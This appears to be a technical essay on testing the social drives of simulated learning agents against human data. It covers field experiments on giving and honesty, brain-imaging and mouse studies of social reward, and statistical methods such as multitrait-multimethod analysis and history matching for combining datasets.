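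Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reanalysed experiments run in both settings. The lab and field results corresponded closely, with a rank correlation of 0.73, although the way researchers choose such comparisons may have distorted that figure. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, think that strong conclusions must wait for more field experiments that connect the laboratory with natural settings. For now, an experimenter has better grounds to expect an agent to reproduce a laboratory response outside the laboratory than to expect it to reproduce a laboratory rate.

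### The same people in games and in the field

If a drive is stronger in some people than in others, those people should be more generous both in games and elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, tested this and reviewed earlier studies. They had described the experiment in a working paper, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015). The 363 participants came to a London laboratory on three days. On the second day they played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. As they left on the third day, carrying £30 in notes and coins, a research assistant asked each for one of five favours. Of those asked for each favour, 88 per cent helped carry boxes, 70 per cent lent their phone, 58 per cent gave to a children's charity, 50 per cent gave to the laboratory's research and 33 per cent gave to an environmental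 charity.

Only one of 48 correlations between game decisions and field behaviour was significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, which counts 40 correlations, reports that none stays significant after a correction for the number of tests. Many of the game decisions did correlate with one another, some above 0.4. People were therefore fairly consistent across games, but this consistency did not visibly extend to how they treated the assistant outside the door.

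The experiment could easily have missed a weak connection, because each favour involved only 44 to 73 people, and only half of them had made some of the game decisions. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would be significant only about 16 per cent of the time. A correlation of that size is realistic. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the correlations in the 2019 review averaged 0.14 and that 39.7 per cent of them were significant.

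Wang and Navarro-Martinez then changed the dictator game step by step until it resembled a field situation. Students in Barcelona played one or two versions of the game. A few days later, a woman with a collection bucket asked them for a donation as they crossed a university square. Some weeks after that, they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded which links they clicked.

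| Dictator game | Correlation with donating | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Another student receives the money | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| A charity receives it | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Charity, and the player has earned the money | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Charity, earned money, and a collector asks in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The last version was almost the same as the field situation. Its correlation of 0.65 shows that people respond consistently when someone with a bucket asks them to give their own money, but it isn't evidence of a general concern for others. Donating and interest in volunteering correlated at only 0.02, though clicks on an email are a crude measure of willingness to help.

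These low correlations are useful reference data because a simulated population can match human averages and still be unlike people, if the agents that give most in the dictator game also give most everywhere else. Suppose an agent's score in each of two situations depends partly on its general generosity and partly on something specific to that situation, in the same proportions in both. A correlation of 0.14 then means that general generosity accounts for 14 per cent of the variance in each score.

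For a fair comparison, the same agents must face several kinds of request, with possessions they have earned and the option of walking away. Helping rates are poor targets because they depend so much on the favour requested. A better target is how helping changes when it requires a greater sacrifice. For example, average gifts to charity fell from €2.24 to €1.34 out of €5 when players had earned the money. Different people played the two versions, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

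### Casino chips in Las Vegas

Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer went further in 2013 and ran a dictator game without telling the players they were in one. At bus stops in Las Vegas, an accomplice who claimed to be in a hurry gave people $20 in casino chips while a second accomplice stood nearby. Some people just received the chips, and others were also told that they could share them with the person next to them. Nobody in either group shared anything. A third group knew it was an experiment and gave amounts similar to those given in laboratory games.

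The experiment suggests that much laboratory giving is a response to being asked by a researcher to divide money. It doesn't show that people lack sympathy, because the stranger had no visible need for the money, and an agent that values another person's dollar at half its own would also keep all the chips. The groups were also small. If none of 30 people share, for example, the true rate of sharing could still be nearly 10 per cent.

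For a comparable test, a simulated agent should encounter windfalls and bystanders in its ordinary life, and the test episode should look like any other. The experimenter can then add an observer who asks the agent to divide the windfall. The best target is the difference in giving with and without this observer, because a completely selfish agent would also match the zero rate of giving. A response to need would reveal even more about sympathy, but Winking and Mizer did not vary how needy the stranger looked.

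### Misdirected letters

People were far more generous in other field experiments. Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner (2013) first had people play a dictator game in which the experimenters could not tell who gave what. The same people later received a letter that seemed to have gone to the wrong address, four to five weeks after the game in one study and two years after it in another. The letter contained €10 or 20 Swiss francs, the same sum as in the game. People who had given something in the game returned the letter more often than those who had given nothing. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez nevertheless classify the paper's evidence as mixed.

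Jan Stoop (2014) measured whether people in the Netherlands returned misdelivered envelopes, and compared this with giving in three other experiments that moved in steps from the field to students in a laboratory. He found similarly high levels of prosocial behaviour in all four, whether or not people knew they were in an experiment.

The money in a letter belongs to somebody else, so these results don't necessarily contradict the one from Las Vegas. Keeping a stranger's letter breaks a rule, unlike keeping a gift of casino chips. Returning the letter may therefore express honesty, or a learned respect for property, more than a wish to make the addressee happy.

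An agent can take the lost-letter test only if its world has ownership. It must be able to see whom the letter is for, and must have grown up among others who object when someone keeps their things. Returning the letter should also take some effort. The return rate alone is a weak target, because someone who forgets the letter on a shelf gets the same score as a thief. Varying the effort and measuring how quickly returns fall would be more informative, as would varying how badly the addressee needs the contents.

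### Lost wallets

In 2019 Alain Cohn and colleagues published a much larger test of honesty, with 17,303 wallets in 355 cities and 40 countries. A research assistant walked into a bank, hotel, museum, post office or similar place, handed a wallet to an employee, said he had found it on the street, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a key, a shopping list, and business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some wallets also held the equivalent of $13.45 in local money, and in three countries some held $94.15. The researchers recorded whether anyone emailed the owner within 100 days.

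| Share of wallets reported | No money | $13.45 | $94.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 countries | 40% | 51% | Not tested |
| United States, United Kingdom and Poland | 46% | 61% | 72% |

The rate was higher for wallets containing money in 38 of the 40 countries. Most people the researchers asked to predict the results expected the opposite, so an experimenter relying on intuition would probably have given the agent a target with the wrong sign. The figures are also unusually precise. With about 8,000 wallets in each group, and assuming employees responded independently, the 90 per cent interval for the overall rise of 11 points extends only about 1.3 points either side.

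A simple sympathy drive has trouble with this result. Let *m* be the money in the wallet, *h* the value of the other contents to the owner, and *c* the effort of returning it. An agent that weighs the owner's gain by *k* returns the wallet if

*k*(*m* + *h*) > *m* + *c*

With *k* = 0.5, *h* = 20 and *c* = 5, the agent returns an empty wallet because 0.5 × 20 = 10 is more than 5. It keeps a wallet holding 13 because 0.5 × (20 + 13) = 16.5 is less than 5 + 13 = 18. For any *k* below 1, more money makes returning less attractive. Cohn and colleagues suggest that people also dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and their survey respondents said that keeping a wallet felt more like stealing when it contained more money. If this dislike lowers the agent's reward by *t* for each unit it keeps, more money makes returning more attractive whenever *k* + *t* is above 1. The *t* term could come from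 Approval Reward or from a learned rule against theft.

Sympathy alone could still explain the result if most employees never consider taking the money. They would then write whenever *k*(*m* + *h*) is more than *c*, so more money would make an email more worthwhile. The score can't separate these explanations, because a missing email doesn't show what happened to the wallet.

This weakness became the main objection to the study, especially to its ranking of countries. China came last among the 40, with emails for about 7 per cent of wallets without money and 22 per cent of those with it, while Switzerland was above 70 per cent in both conditions. Critics pointed out that emailing a stranger is less usual in some countries than in others. In 2023 Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China and also went back to ask for the wallets. Employees had sent emails for roughly a quarter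 of them, much as before, but the researchers recovered more than three quarters. Many employees had apparently kept the wallet safe and waited for the owner. Yang and colleagues link this to collectivism, which is plausible but less certain. Email rates are therefore a poor way to compare honesty between countries. The objection applies less to the rise in emails when wallets contained money, since the same habits affect both conditions, but that rise may reflect greater effort rather than greater honesty.

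The key is a cleaner test of sympathy. It is valuable only to the owner, so adding it increases the owner's need without making the wallet more tempting to keep. In the same three countries, employees were about 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also contained a key. An agent should show this rise if it has a sympathy drive, but not if it only avoids theft.

To take the test, an agent would need a job that involves receiving lost items, a way to contact their owners, and a safe place to store them. It should also be able to keep the money unnoticed. The experimenter should score contacting the owner, storing the wallet and taking the money separately. The responses to the key and to the money are both better targets than the overall rate, and the response to the key bears more directly on concern for the owner.

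### Small requests at home

Most everyday help is between people who know each other and involves no money. Giovanni Rossi and colleagues (2023) studied more than 40 hours of video of families, friends and neighbours in eight cultures, including Italian and Polish speakers in Europe, Lao speakers in Laos and Murrinhpatha speakers in Aboriginal Australia. They found more than 1,000 requests for immediate, easy help, such as passing a knife, or about one every two minutes. People complied with 79 per cent, ignored 11 per cent and refused 10 per cent, usually giving a reason when they refused.

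Responses to requests varied much less between cultures than behavior in economic games does. Murrinhpatha speakers ignored requests most often, but only about a quarter of the time. People also helped relatives and non-relatives at similar rates. House and colleagues found that children's generosity also varied little between societies when they didn't have to give anything up.

The rate of 79 per cent is more reliable than most in this field, but a selfish agent could match it. Suppose passing a knife lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 and receiving help later raises it by 0.5. Complying then benefits the agent whenever a refusal would reduce its chance of getting that help by more than 20 percentage points. A refusal could plausibly do so among people who live together and ask each other for something every few minutes.

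A simulated household would need companions who remember one another, share tasks, and can ask for things by word or gesture. The agent should sometimes be busy or unable to help, because people often refuse for these reasons. The recordings can show whether an agent is roughly as helpful as people at home, but they include no experiments that vary how demanding a request is or how much the help is needed. To learn about the agent's drives, the experimenter would have to make requests gradually more demanding, or let the agent help a companion who can never return the favour. Reference data for these tests would have to come from people who faced the same changes.

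## Brain signals of social reward and unfairness

Different drives can produce the same act, in field studies as well as in games. In a simulation, the experimenter can tell the drives apart because the program can record the agent's reward at every step. To check that record against people, the experimenter needs a measure of human reward, and the closest one available is brain activity.

### What functional MRI measures

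Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Blood flow increases around active neurons, and the scanner detects the resulting change in blood oxygen in blocks of tissue a few millimetres wide, called voxels. This blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal peaks about five seconds after the neurons fire and pools the activity of many neurons that may be doing different things. The signal has no natural unit, so researchers usually compare conditions. For example, they subtract the signal during fair offers from the signal during unfair ones and look for regions where the difference is reliably above zero.

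### Unfair offers and the insula

*The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, 2003) reported brain scans of 19 people responding to offers to split $10. Each person received ten offers that supposedly came from people they had met beforehand, and ten identical offers from a computer. Half of the offers were $5 and the rest were $1, $2 or $3. Unfair human offers produced more activity than fair ones in the anterior insula, a region of cortex folded inside the side of the brain, and in two frontal areas. The insula also responded more to $1 offers than to $2 offers, which rarity cannot explain because both came equally often. Low offers from a person produced more insula activity than the same offers from the computer.

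People with stronger insula responses rejected more unfair offers, with a correlation of 0.45 in the right insula. With only 19 people, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0 to 0.75, so the true correlation could be strong or close to zero.

Later work supports the basic contrast between unfair and fair offers. *Testosterone Administration Related Differences in Brain Activation during the Ultimatum Game*, with 68 people, found this contrast in the insula and several other regions after correcting for the number of voxels tested. *Neural correlates of decision making after unfair treatment* found it only in 20 voxels in the right anterior insula, and without such a correction. Coordinate meta-analyses pool the locations of peak activity from many studies and test whether they cluster more than expected by chance. According to *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders*,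 meta-analyses have linked unfair offers to the insula, the amygdala, frontal areas and reward areas. Pooling locations can show where studies tend to find activity but not how large the effect is, and studies that found nothing contribute no locations.

The meaning of the insula response is less clear. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* compared the ultimatum game with the impunity game, in which a rejection costs the proposer nothing. The insula was more active when people received and rejected unfair offers in both games, so its response does not depend on being able to punish. In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, 15 people rejected about 45 per cent of unfair offers, again with activity in the right anterior insula. The researchers concluded that this activity reflects emotion and not a social preference. But both explanations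 could be true, because a social drive might work by producing an emotion.

In *Disentangling self- and fairness-related neural mechanisms involved in the ultimatum game*, Corradi-Dell’Acqua, Civai and colleagues had responders decide both for themselves and on behalf of someone else. The left anterior insula was associated with rejections in both cases, and a medial frontal area only with rejections of offers to the responders themselves. The Fehr–Schmidt reward compares only an agent's own payoff with other people's, so it would give the agent no reason to react when a third person gets a poor offer, and wounded pride doesn't easily explain that reaction either.

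### Cooperation, giving and the striatum

The striatum is a group of structures deep in the brain that receives dopamine, a chemical signal important for learning from reward. *A Neural Basis for Social Cooperation* (Rilling, Gutman and colleagues, 2002) reports brain scans of 36 women who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in two experiments. Mutual cooperation with a human partner activated the lower front part of the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, another area that responds to rewards. Of the game's four possible outcomes, mutual cooperation produced the largest response in the striatum in 30 of 61 sessions, about twice the number expected by chance.

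Money alone does not explain this result. Earning $2 by cooperating with a person produced more activity than earning $2 without a partner, and mutual cooperation with a computer did not activate the same part of the striatum. However, the women gave different reasons for disliking the more profitable outcome in which they exploited their partner. Some felt guilty, which suggests a social drive, but some were worried about their later earnings because they expected the partner to retaliate.

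Charitable giving offers no prospect of repayment. In *Human Fronto-Mesolimbic Networks Guide Decisions about Charitable Donation*, Moll, Krueger and colleagues (2006) let 19 people keep up to $128 or give up some of it to anonymously support or oppose charities. They gave up $51 on average. The striatum was active both when they earned money and when they donated, and its lower part, the ventral striatum, was more active for donations.

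Harbaugh (2007), in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, separated two reasons for giving. Nineteen women each received $100 and saw a series of transfers to a food bank, some compulsory, like a tax, and others that they could refuse. Activity in the ventral striatum rose with the food bank's gain even when the transfer was compulsory. The ten women who responded more strongly to the food bank's gains than to their own accepted 58 per cent of the voluntary transfers that cost them money, while the other nine accepted 31 per cent. These brain responses came from the compulsory transfers, so the voluntary choices could not have produced them.

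Voluntary transfers produced still more activity in parts of the striatum, and the women reported more satisfaction. One reason is that they could refuse transfers they disliked, but some of the difference remained after Harbaugh's team allowed for refusals. Economists call satisfaction from the charity's gain pure altruism, and satisfaction from one's own gift warm glow. A specification could include both:

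*r* = (*k* + *wv*) × *C* − *m*

where *C* is the charity's gain, *m* is the giver's loss, and *v* is 1 for a voluntary transfer and 0 for a compulsory one. Sympathy Reward would contribute to *k*, and Approval Reward might contribute to *w*. But earlier studies had found that these areas respond more to rewards people bring about themselves, even outside charity. Part of *w* could therefore be a general preference for being in control.

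### From activity to motive

In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack criticized reverse inference, which means concluding from activity in a region that a particular mental process is taking place. The strength of the inference depends on how often the region is active without that process:

odds after the scan = odds before × P(active | process) / P(active | no process)

Using a database of published studies, Poldrack estimated the last ratio at about 2.3 for Broca's area, a region known for its role in language. Activity there would therefore raise the probability that a task involves language from 50 to only 69 per cent. The insula is probably no more specific to unfairness than Broca's area is to language. Sanfey's team interpreted insula activity as a sign of negative emotion, but noted that the insula also responds to pain, hunger and thirst. Moll and colleagues linked donations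 to social attachment partly by the same kind of inference. One area that responded to donations also responds when people look at their own babies or romantic partners, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Reverse inference is even weaker as evidence that a drive is innate. The striatum responds to money, which people learn to value. Its response to a donation can show that the donation had value for the giver, but that value may also be learned.

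Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 19 people, a correlation is significant only if it exceeds about 0.46, so a study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.3 less than a quarter of the time. Moll and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.87 between activity at one frontal location and how much voluntary work people said they did. If they chose the location because the correlation was highest there, that figure is too high.

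The choice of analysis can also change the result. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making gambles and asked them to test nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the data the same way. For five of the hypotheses, between 21 and 37 per cent of the teams reported a significant result. An experimenter should therefore prefer contrasts that several teams have found in separate samples, such as the insula's response to unfair offers.

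### Social need in mice

Byrnes places innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so even perfect fMRI studies of the striatum would miss much of what he wants to find. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he quotes the neuroscientist Cornelius Gross, who says that fMRI can't readily show the hypothalamus because it is so small. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* lists the hypothalamus among the areas active during charitable giving, but it compared giving with rest, and the two differ in many ways besides generosity.

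In mice, researchers can record from small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and switch them on or off. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days. Mice that were separated for longer spent more time in contact when reunited. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days.

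The researchers found two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. One was active during isolation and fell silent at reunion, and the other did the opposite. When the researchers activated the isolation neurons in mice already in company, the mice sought more contact. The mice also avoided the place where this happened, which suggests that the activity was unpleasant. Inhibiting the isolation neurons reduced contact after a separation. Activating the reunion neurons also reduced it, but inhibiting them did not increase it, so other mechanisms probably help satisfy the need for contact.

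The relevant sense was touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider later sought as much contact as mice that had been completely alone. Isolated mice also preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and running through the cloth tunnel 30 times reduced the contact they later sought. In recordings from 42 neurons, the cloth inhibited more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and excited about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons.

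These experiments are better evidence of a cause than human scans, because the researchers changed the neurons' activity and saw the behaviour change. But most used fewer than a dozen mice, and the results varied between strains. A second common strain sought less contact after isolation and showed no preference for cloth. In *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) report that the effects of isolation depend on sex and context, so the female results may not apply to males.

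The lateral habenula is a brain area involved in unpleasant states. *The lateral habenula as a master regulator* describes an experiment in which habenula activity in adolescent rats increased with the length of isolation, and inactivating the habenula reduced their play. In Liu and colleagues' mice, stimulating the connection from the isolation neurons to the habenula caused avoidance but did not increase social contact. The habenula may therefore be necessary for some social behaviour but not sufficient to produce it.

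A specification based on these results would need an internal state, which the formula *k* × *f* × *e* lacks. Suppose a need *N* rises by 1 for each day alone, up to 5, and each minute of touch reduces *N* by 5 per cent of its current value. If the reward is the fall in *N*, the first minute of a reunion after five days gives a reward of 0.25. After an hour, *N* is down to 0.23 and another minute gives only about 0.01.

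### Which agent variable to compare

An agent has no insula, and its reward has no units in common with a BOLD signal, so comparing locations or sizes would be meaningless. The experimenter can compare which events raise a variable, in what order and when. This requires choosing the right variable. In many reinforcement learners, the prediction error is

*δ* = *r* + γ*V*(next state) − *V*(current state)

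where *V* is the reward the agent expects from a state onwards. The error is positive when things go better than expected.

| Agent variable | Nearest brain measurement | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error *δ* | Dopamine release; ventral striatum | Sign, and decline as outcomes become expected |
| Learned value *V* | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Order of options before a choice |
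| Penalty for unfairness, part of *r* | Anterior insula, tentatively | Order of offers |
| Need for company *N* | Isolation neurons in mice | Rise during isolation, fall on contact |

*Opposing BOLD responses to reciprocated and unreciprocated altruism in putative reward pathways* (2004) illustrates the first row. Nineteen people played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The signal in the ventral striatum rose when a partner returned their cooperation and fell when the partner did not. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex showed the same pattern, so the first two rows overlap.

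Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 if its partner returns its cooperation and 0 otherwise. If it expects cooperation with probability 0.6, its prediction errors are +0.4 and −0.6. With a partner it trusts more, whose cooperation it expects with probability 0.9, they are +0.1 and −0.9. The rewards are 1 and 0 in both cases, so comparing striatal activity with the reward *r* instead of the prediction error *δ* would make a correct agent appear to fail.

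A selfish agent would pass this test too, because returned cooperation also pays more money. Kuss, Falk and colleagues (2011) provide a better test in *A reward prediction error for charitable donations reveals outcome orientation of donators*. They let 33 people choose payoffs for themselves and a charity, then cancelled some of the chosen outcomes. The same part of the ventral striatum showed prediction errors for both people's own payoffs and the charity's. An agent that cares only about its own money should have no prediction error when the charity alone loses a payment.

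### Order and timing

If two outcomes appear without warning and have no later consequences, the agent has the same expectation before both. Subtracting one prediction error from the other then leaves the difference between the two rewards, so Harbaugh's experiment can test the reward function. For a given gain to the food bank at no cost to the giver, an agent with only *k* should respond equally to voluntary and compulsory transfers, while an agent with only *w* should not respond to compulsory ones. People respond most to voluntary transfers, less to compulsory ones and least to no transfer, and an agent needs both *k* and *w* to reproduce that order. The experimenter should also compare the agent's responses to rewards it chooses for itself and rewards it simply receives, to check whether *w* is just a preference for being in control.

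Random numbers would put three conditions in the same order as the human data one time in six. An experimenter who tries three agent variables against four brain regions makes 12 comparisons, and if these were independent, at least one would match by chance about 89 per cent of the time. The plan should therefore choose one pairing of variable and region in advance and use more conditions. With five conditions, a random match would occur one time in 120.

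Because the BOLD signal is slow, tests of timing need events several seconds apart. In Sanfey's experiment, the partner's photograph appeared six seconds before the offer. If people met the same partners repeatedly, the striatal response to a generous partner should gradually move from the offer to the photograph, as the agent's prediction error would. Sanfey's participants met each partner only once, so this comparison needs new human data.

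A match in order and timing would support the claim that the agent and people find the same events rewarding, in the same order. It wouldn't show that the human reward is innate, because a learned value can produce the same prediction errors. The mouse experiments come closer to an innate mechanism, and the experimenter can repeat the interventions from those experiments in an agent by changing *N* directly.

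| Intervention | Mice | Agent with a need for touch | Agent with only sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer isolation | More contact at reunion | More contact | No change |
| Need signal switched on in company | Seek contact, avoid the place | Seeks contact, avoids the place | Has no such signal |
| Companion heard and smelled but not touched | As much contact afterwards as after full isolation | Same as mice | No change |
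| Soft cloth and no companion | Less contact afterwards | Less contact | No change |

The second column describes the strain that was most sensitive to isolation. The agent with a need for touch matches that strain in every row, but its reward does not depend on how its companion feels. To care about the companion's welfare, it will need another drive.

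## Combining several datasets into one test

An agent could match the isolated mice and still fail every test of generosity, so validating a set of social drives takes several datasets. Averaging the agent's scores, the simplest way to combine them, makes sense only if the tests measure the same construct. They may not, since people who have taken several of them often score high on one and low on another.

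### Do the measures share a construct?

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. Two tests may correlate because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. To find out which, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and set out all the correlations in a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The same trait measured by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. That correlation should also exceed those between different traits, even traits measured by the same method. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be the same whichever methods researchers use.

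One of their examples is a 1937 study of drives in rats. Hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated 0.48 with hunger measured with an activity wheel. But hunger and thirst, both measured with the wheel, correlated 0.87, about as highly as each wheel measure correlated with its own retest. The wheel scores probably depended more on how much a rat tends to run than on which drive was making it run.

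In *The Structure of Human Prosociality* (2016), Böckler, Tusche and Singer gave 14 measures to 187 adults and then to another 142. One was a maze game in which players looked for treasure with a limited number of keys and could use some to clear another player's path. In the punishment games, players could spend their own money to reduce the earnings of someone who had made a low offer, either to them or to a third person. Participants also filled in questionnaires about how helpful and empathic they were.

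| Pair of measures | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator giving, helping in the maze | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Dictator giving, donating to charity | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Punishing as the victim, punishing as an onlooker | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Dictator giving, punishing as the victim | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| Helping in the maze, punishing as the victim | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Helping in the maze, describing oneself as helpful | −0.02 | 0.02 |
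| Describing oneself as helpful, describing oneself as empathic | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The last two rows fail Campbell and Fiske's test. The helpfulness questionnaire correlates with another questionnaire but not with helping, so it is a poor source of reference data for an agent's behaviour.

Giving and punishing are also nearly unrelated, and other researchers have found the same. In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand reported on more than 1,400 people who played several games. Those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and again about four months later, but cooperation did not correlate with punishing people who broke norms. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found in 2012 that people who rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game were no more generous or trustworthy in other games. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, Jonathan Chapman and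 colleagues found that people who punished selfish players also tended to punish generous ones, and that both kinds of punishment were largely unrelated to generosity.

Böckler and her colleagues used factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, and identified four kinds of prosocial behaviour. Critics objected that the solution was improper because it implied negative variances for some measures. The factor for strategic behaviour also relied on a score calculated partly from giving in the dictator game. The team had dropped that factor by the time they published *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018). In this nine-month study, training in care and compassion increased altruistic behaviour, but no form of training changed punishment. When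 an intervention changes one measure but not another, that is better evidence that the two differ than a low correlation between them.

However, punishment scores were unstable. Among 90 people who received no training, first-session punishment scores correlated only 0.22 with scores three months later, compared with 0.67 for altruistic behaviour. If all of that instability is measurement error, a true correlation of 0.3 between altruistic behaviour and punishment would appear as 0.3 × √(0.22 × 0.67), or about 0.12. The data therefore rule out a strong link between giving and punishing, but not a modest one.

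Behaviour may depend on different traits even in games with a similar structure. Popov and Thielmann (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, tested 2,479 people in six games with real payoffs. Unconditional concern for others predicted behaviour in only one of the two games that let players exploit someone. Beliefs about whether other people are prosocial predicted behaviour in both games where a player's earnings depended on what an unknown partner would do.

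Low correlations between two behaviours show that one score cannot stand in for the other. An agent that gives far too much and punishes far too little may have a perfect average, so the experimenter should score the two separately. Low correlations do not prove that the behaviours come from different drives, since a drive that was equally strong in everyone would produce no correlation. The correlations are also reference data. A population of agents that differ only in a single "prosociality" setting, which raises both giving and punishing, would show a strong correlation not found in people.

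### Filtering models by several weak patterns

Ecologists have long had to test simulations against many imprecise observations. In 2005 Volker Grimm and colleagues described this approach as pattern-oriented modelling. The modeller collects several regularities, preferably at different scales, and keeps only the versions of the model that reproduce all of them. Each pattern may be weak evidence alone, but few wrong models will reproduce the whole set. If 30 per cent of 1,000 candidate models reproduce each of five patterns, and the patterns are independent, only two or three models will reproduce all five.

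One of their examples is a model of European beech forests. The modellers designed it to reproduce the mosaic of young and old patches seen from above and the layers of foliage seen from the side. It also reproduced the age structure of the canopy and the distribution of very old trees, which the modellers had not used to build it.

For social drives, the direction of an effect can be a suitable pattern to test. Selfish agents that learn can reproduce the decline in contributions over repeated rounds of a public goods game, but not people's tendency to contribute more when playing with humans than with computers. An agent whose only social drive is sympathy can match both patterns, but it can't reproduce a third, which is that people give less in dictator games when they may also take money.

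Five dictator game averages would be a much weaker test than five different patterns, because an agent that matches one average will probably match the rest. The choice of patterns also determines what the simulation has to contain. For example, it must represent ownership to reproduce the lost-wallet results. *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling* (2021), a review of ecological models, argues that making pattern-oriented modelling more explicit and accessible would help researchers build structurally realistic models. Explicit use of the method has not kept pace with the rapid growth of agent-based modelling.

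### History matching

Pattern filters work well for directions, but some targets are numbers with known uncertainty. History matching, which statisticians developed in the 1990s for models of oil reservoirs, rejects parameter settings whose results are too far from the data. It measures the distance by the implausibility

*I* = |*z* − *s*| / √(*V*ₕ + *V*ₘ + *V*ₛ)

where *z* is the human result and *s* the simulated one. *V*ₕ is the variance of the human estimate, which is its standard error squared. *V*ₘ is the variance of the model discrepancy, the error that would remain even with the best setting because the simulation leaves things out. *V*ₛ is the uncertainty about the simulated result, for instance because the experimenter has run only a few agents.

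The usual cutoff is 3. At least 95 per cent of any distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean, so the known sources of error are unlikely to explain a larger distance.

In the first sample of 187 people, participants gave 32.3 per cent of their money in the dictator game, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points. As victims of low offers they spent 28.9 per cent on punishment, with a standard deviation of 22.1. The standard errors are therefore 1.30 and 1.62 points. Suppose the experimenter allows a model discrepancy of 4 points for each result and knows each simulated average to within 1 point. If a setting called A leads agents to give 36 per cent and spend 10 per cent on punishment, then

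*I*(giving) = |32.3 − 36| / √(1.30² + 4² + 1²) = 3.7 / 4.32 = 0.86

*I*(punishing) = |28.9 − 10| / √(1.62² + 4² + 1²) = 18.9 / 4.43 = 4.27

Setting A passes on giving and fails on punishing. The table adds two other invented settings.

| Setting | Giving | *I* | Punishing | *I* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 0.86 | 10% | 4.27 | Rejected |
| B | 12% | 4.70 | 27% | 0.43 | Rejected |
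| C | 30% | 0.53 | 22% | 1.56 | Kept |

The verdict on each setting depends on the larger of its two implausibilities. Averaging them would give about 2.6 for both A and B, so it would keep two settings that are each badly wrong about one result. With many datasets, however, using the largest value is too strict. If the correct setting had a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 3 on each of 20 independent results, it would exceed 3 at least once 64 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore sometimes use the second-largest value.

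The experimenter repeats the procedure in waves, each time running new settings from the region not yet ruled out. To save time, the experimenter uses a fast statistical approximation called an emulator to predict the full simulation's output, and includes the emulator's error in *V*ₛ. In 2015 Ioannis Andrianakis and colleagues applied this method to a simulation of HIV in Uganda with 22 parameters and 18 results to match. After nine waves, the remaining region was 10¹¹ times smaller than the original, and a run from it had a 65 per cent chance of fitting all 18 results. If the procedure rules out every setting, the experimenter has to reject the specification or accept that the simulation is less accurate than the stated discrepancy allowed.

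That discrepancy is the easiest part of the formula to abuse, since raising it from 4 points to a little over 6 would let setting A pass. No formula gives the right value, but researchers can base a sensible minimum on human data. Böckler's second sample gave 36.6 per cent in the same dictator game, 4.3 points more than the first, so it would be unreasonable to require much closer agreement from agents in a simplified world. Researchers must fix the value before the runs, as they would an equivalence margin.

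In history matching, a large standard error lowers the implausibility, which makes a bad setting more likely to be kept. For example, in John List's experiment, the share of dictators who gave something fell by 36 percentage points when they could also take $1, with a standard error of about 11.6 points. An agent that doesn't react to the taking option at all has an implausibility of 36 / √(11.6² + 4² + 1²) = 2.9, just low enough for its setting to be kept. History matching is therefore suitable for discarding settings, but a claim that the agent matches people still needs an equivalence test, where a large standard error makes the claim harder to support.

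### Which data to fit and which to hold out

The experimenter should use only as many results as it takes to set the parameters, and hold out the rest for the test. If a specification has one parameter for the strength of sympathy and another for the strength of punishment, the experimenter must fit it to at least one result that changes with each. Training copies of the agent with different parameter values shows which results change.

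| What has to be set | Fit to | Hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of concern for others | Giving in the dictator game | Helping in the maze game; effect of the key in a lost wallet |
| Strength of punishment | Punishing as the victim of a low offer | Punishing as an onlooker; rejections when the proposer had no fairer option |
| Noise in choices | Changes when people repeat the same decision | Distribution of cooperator types |

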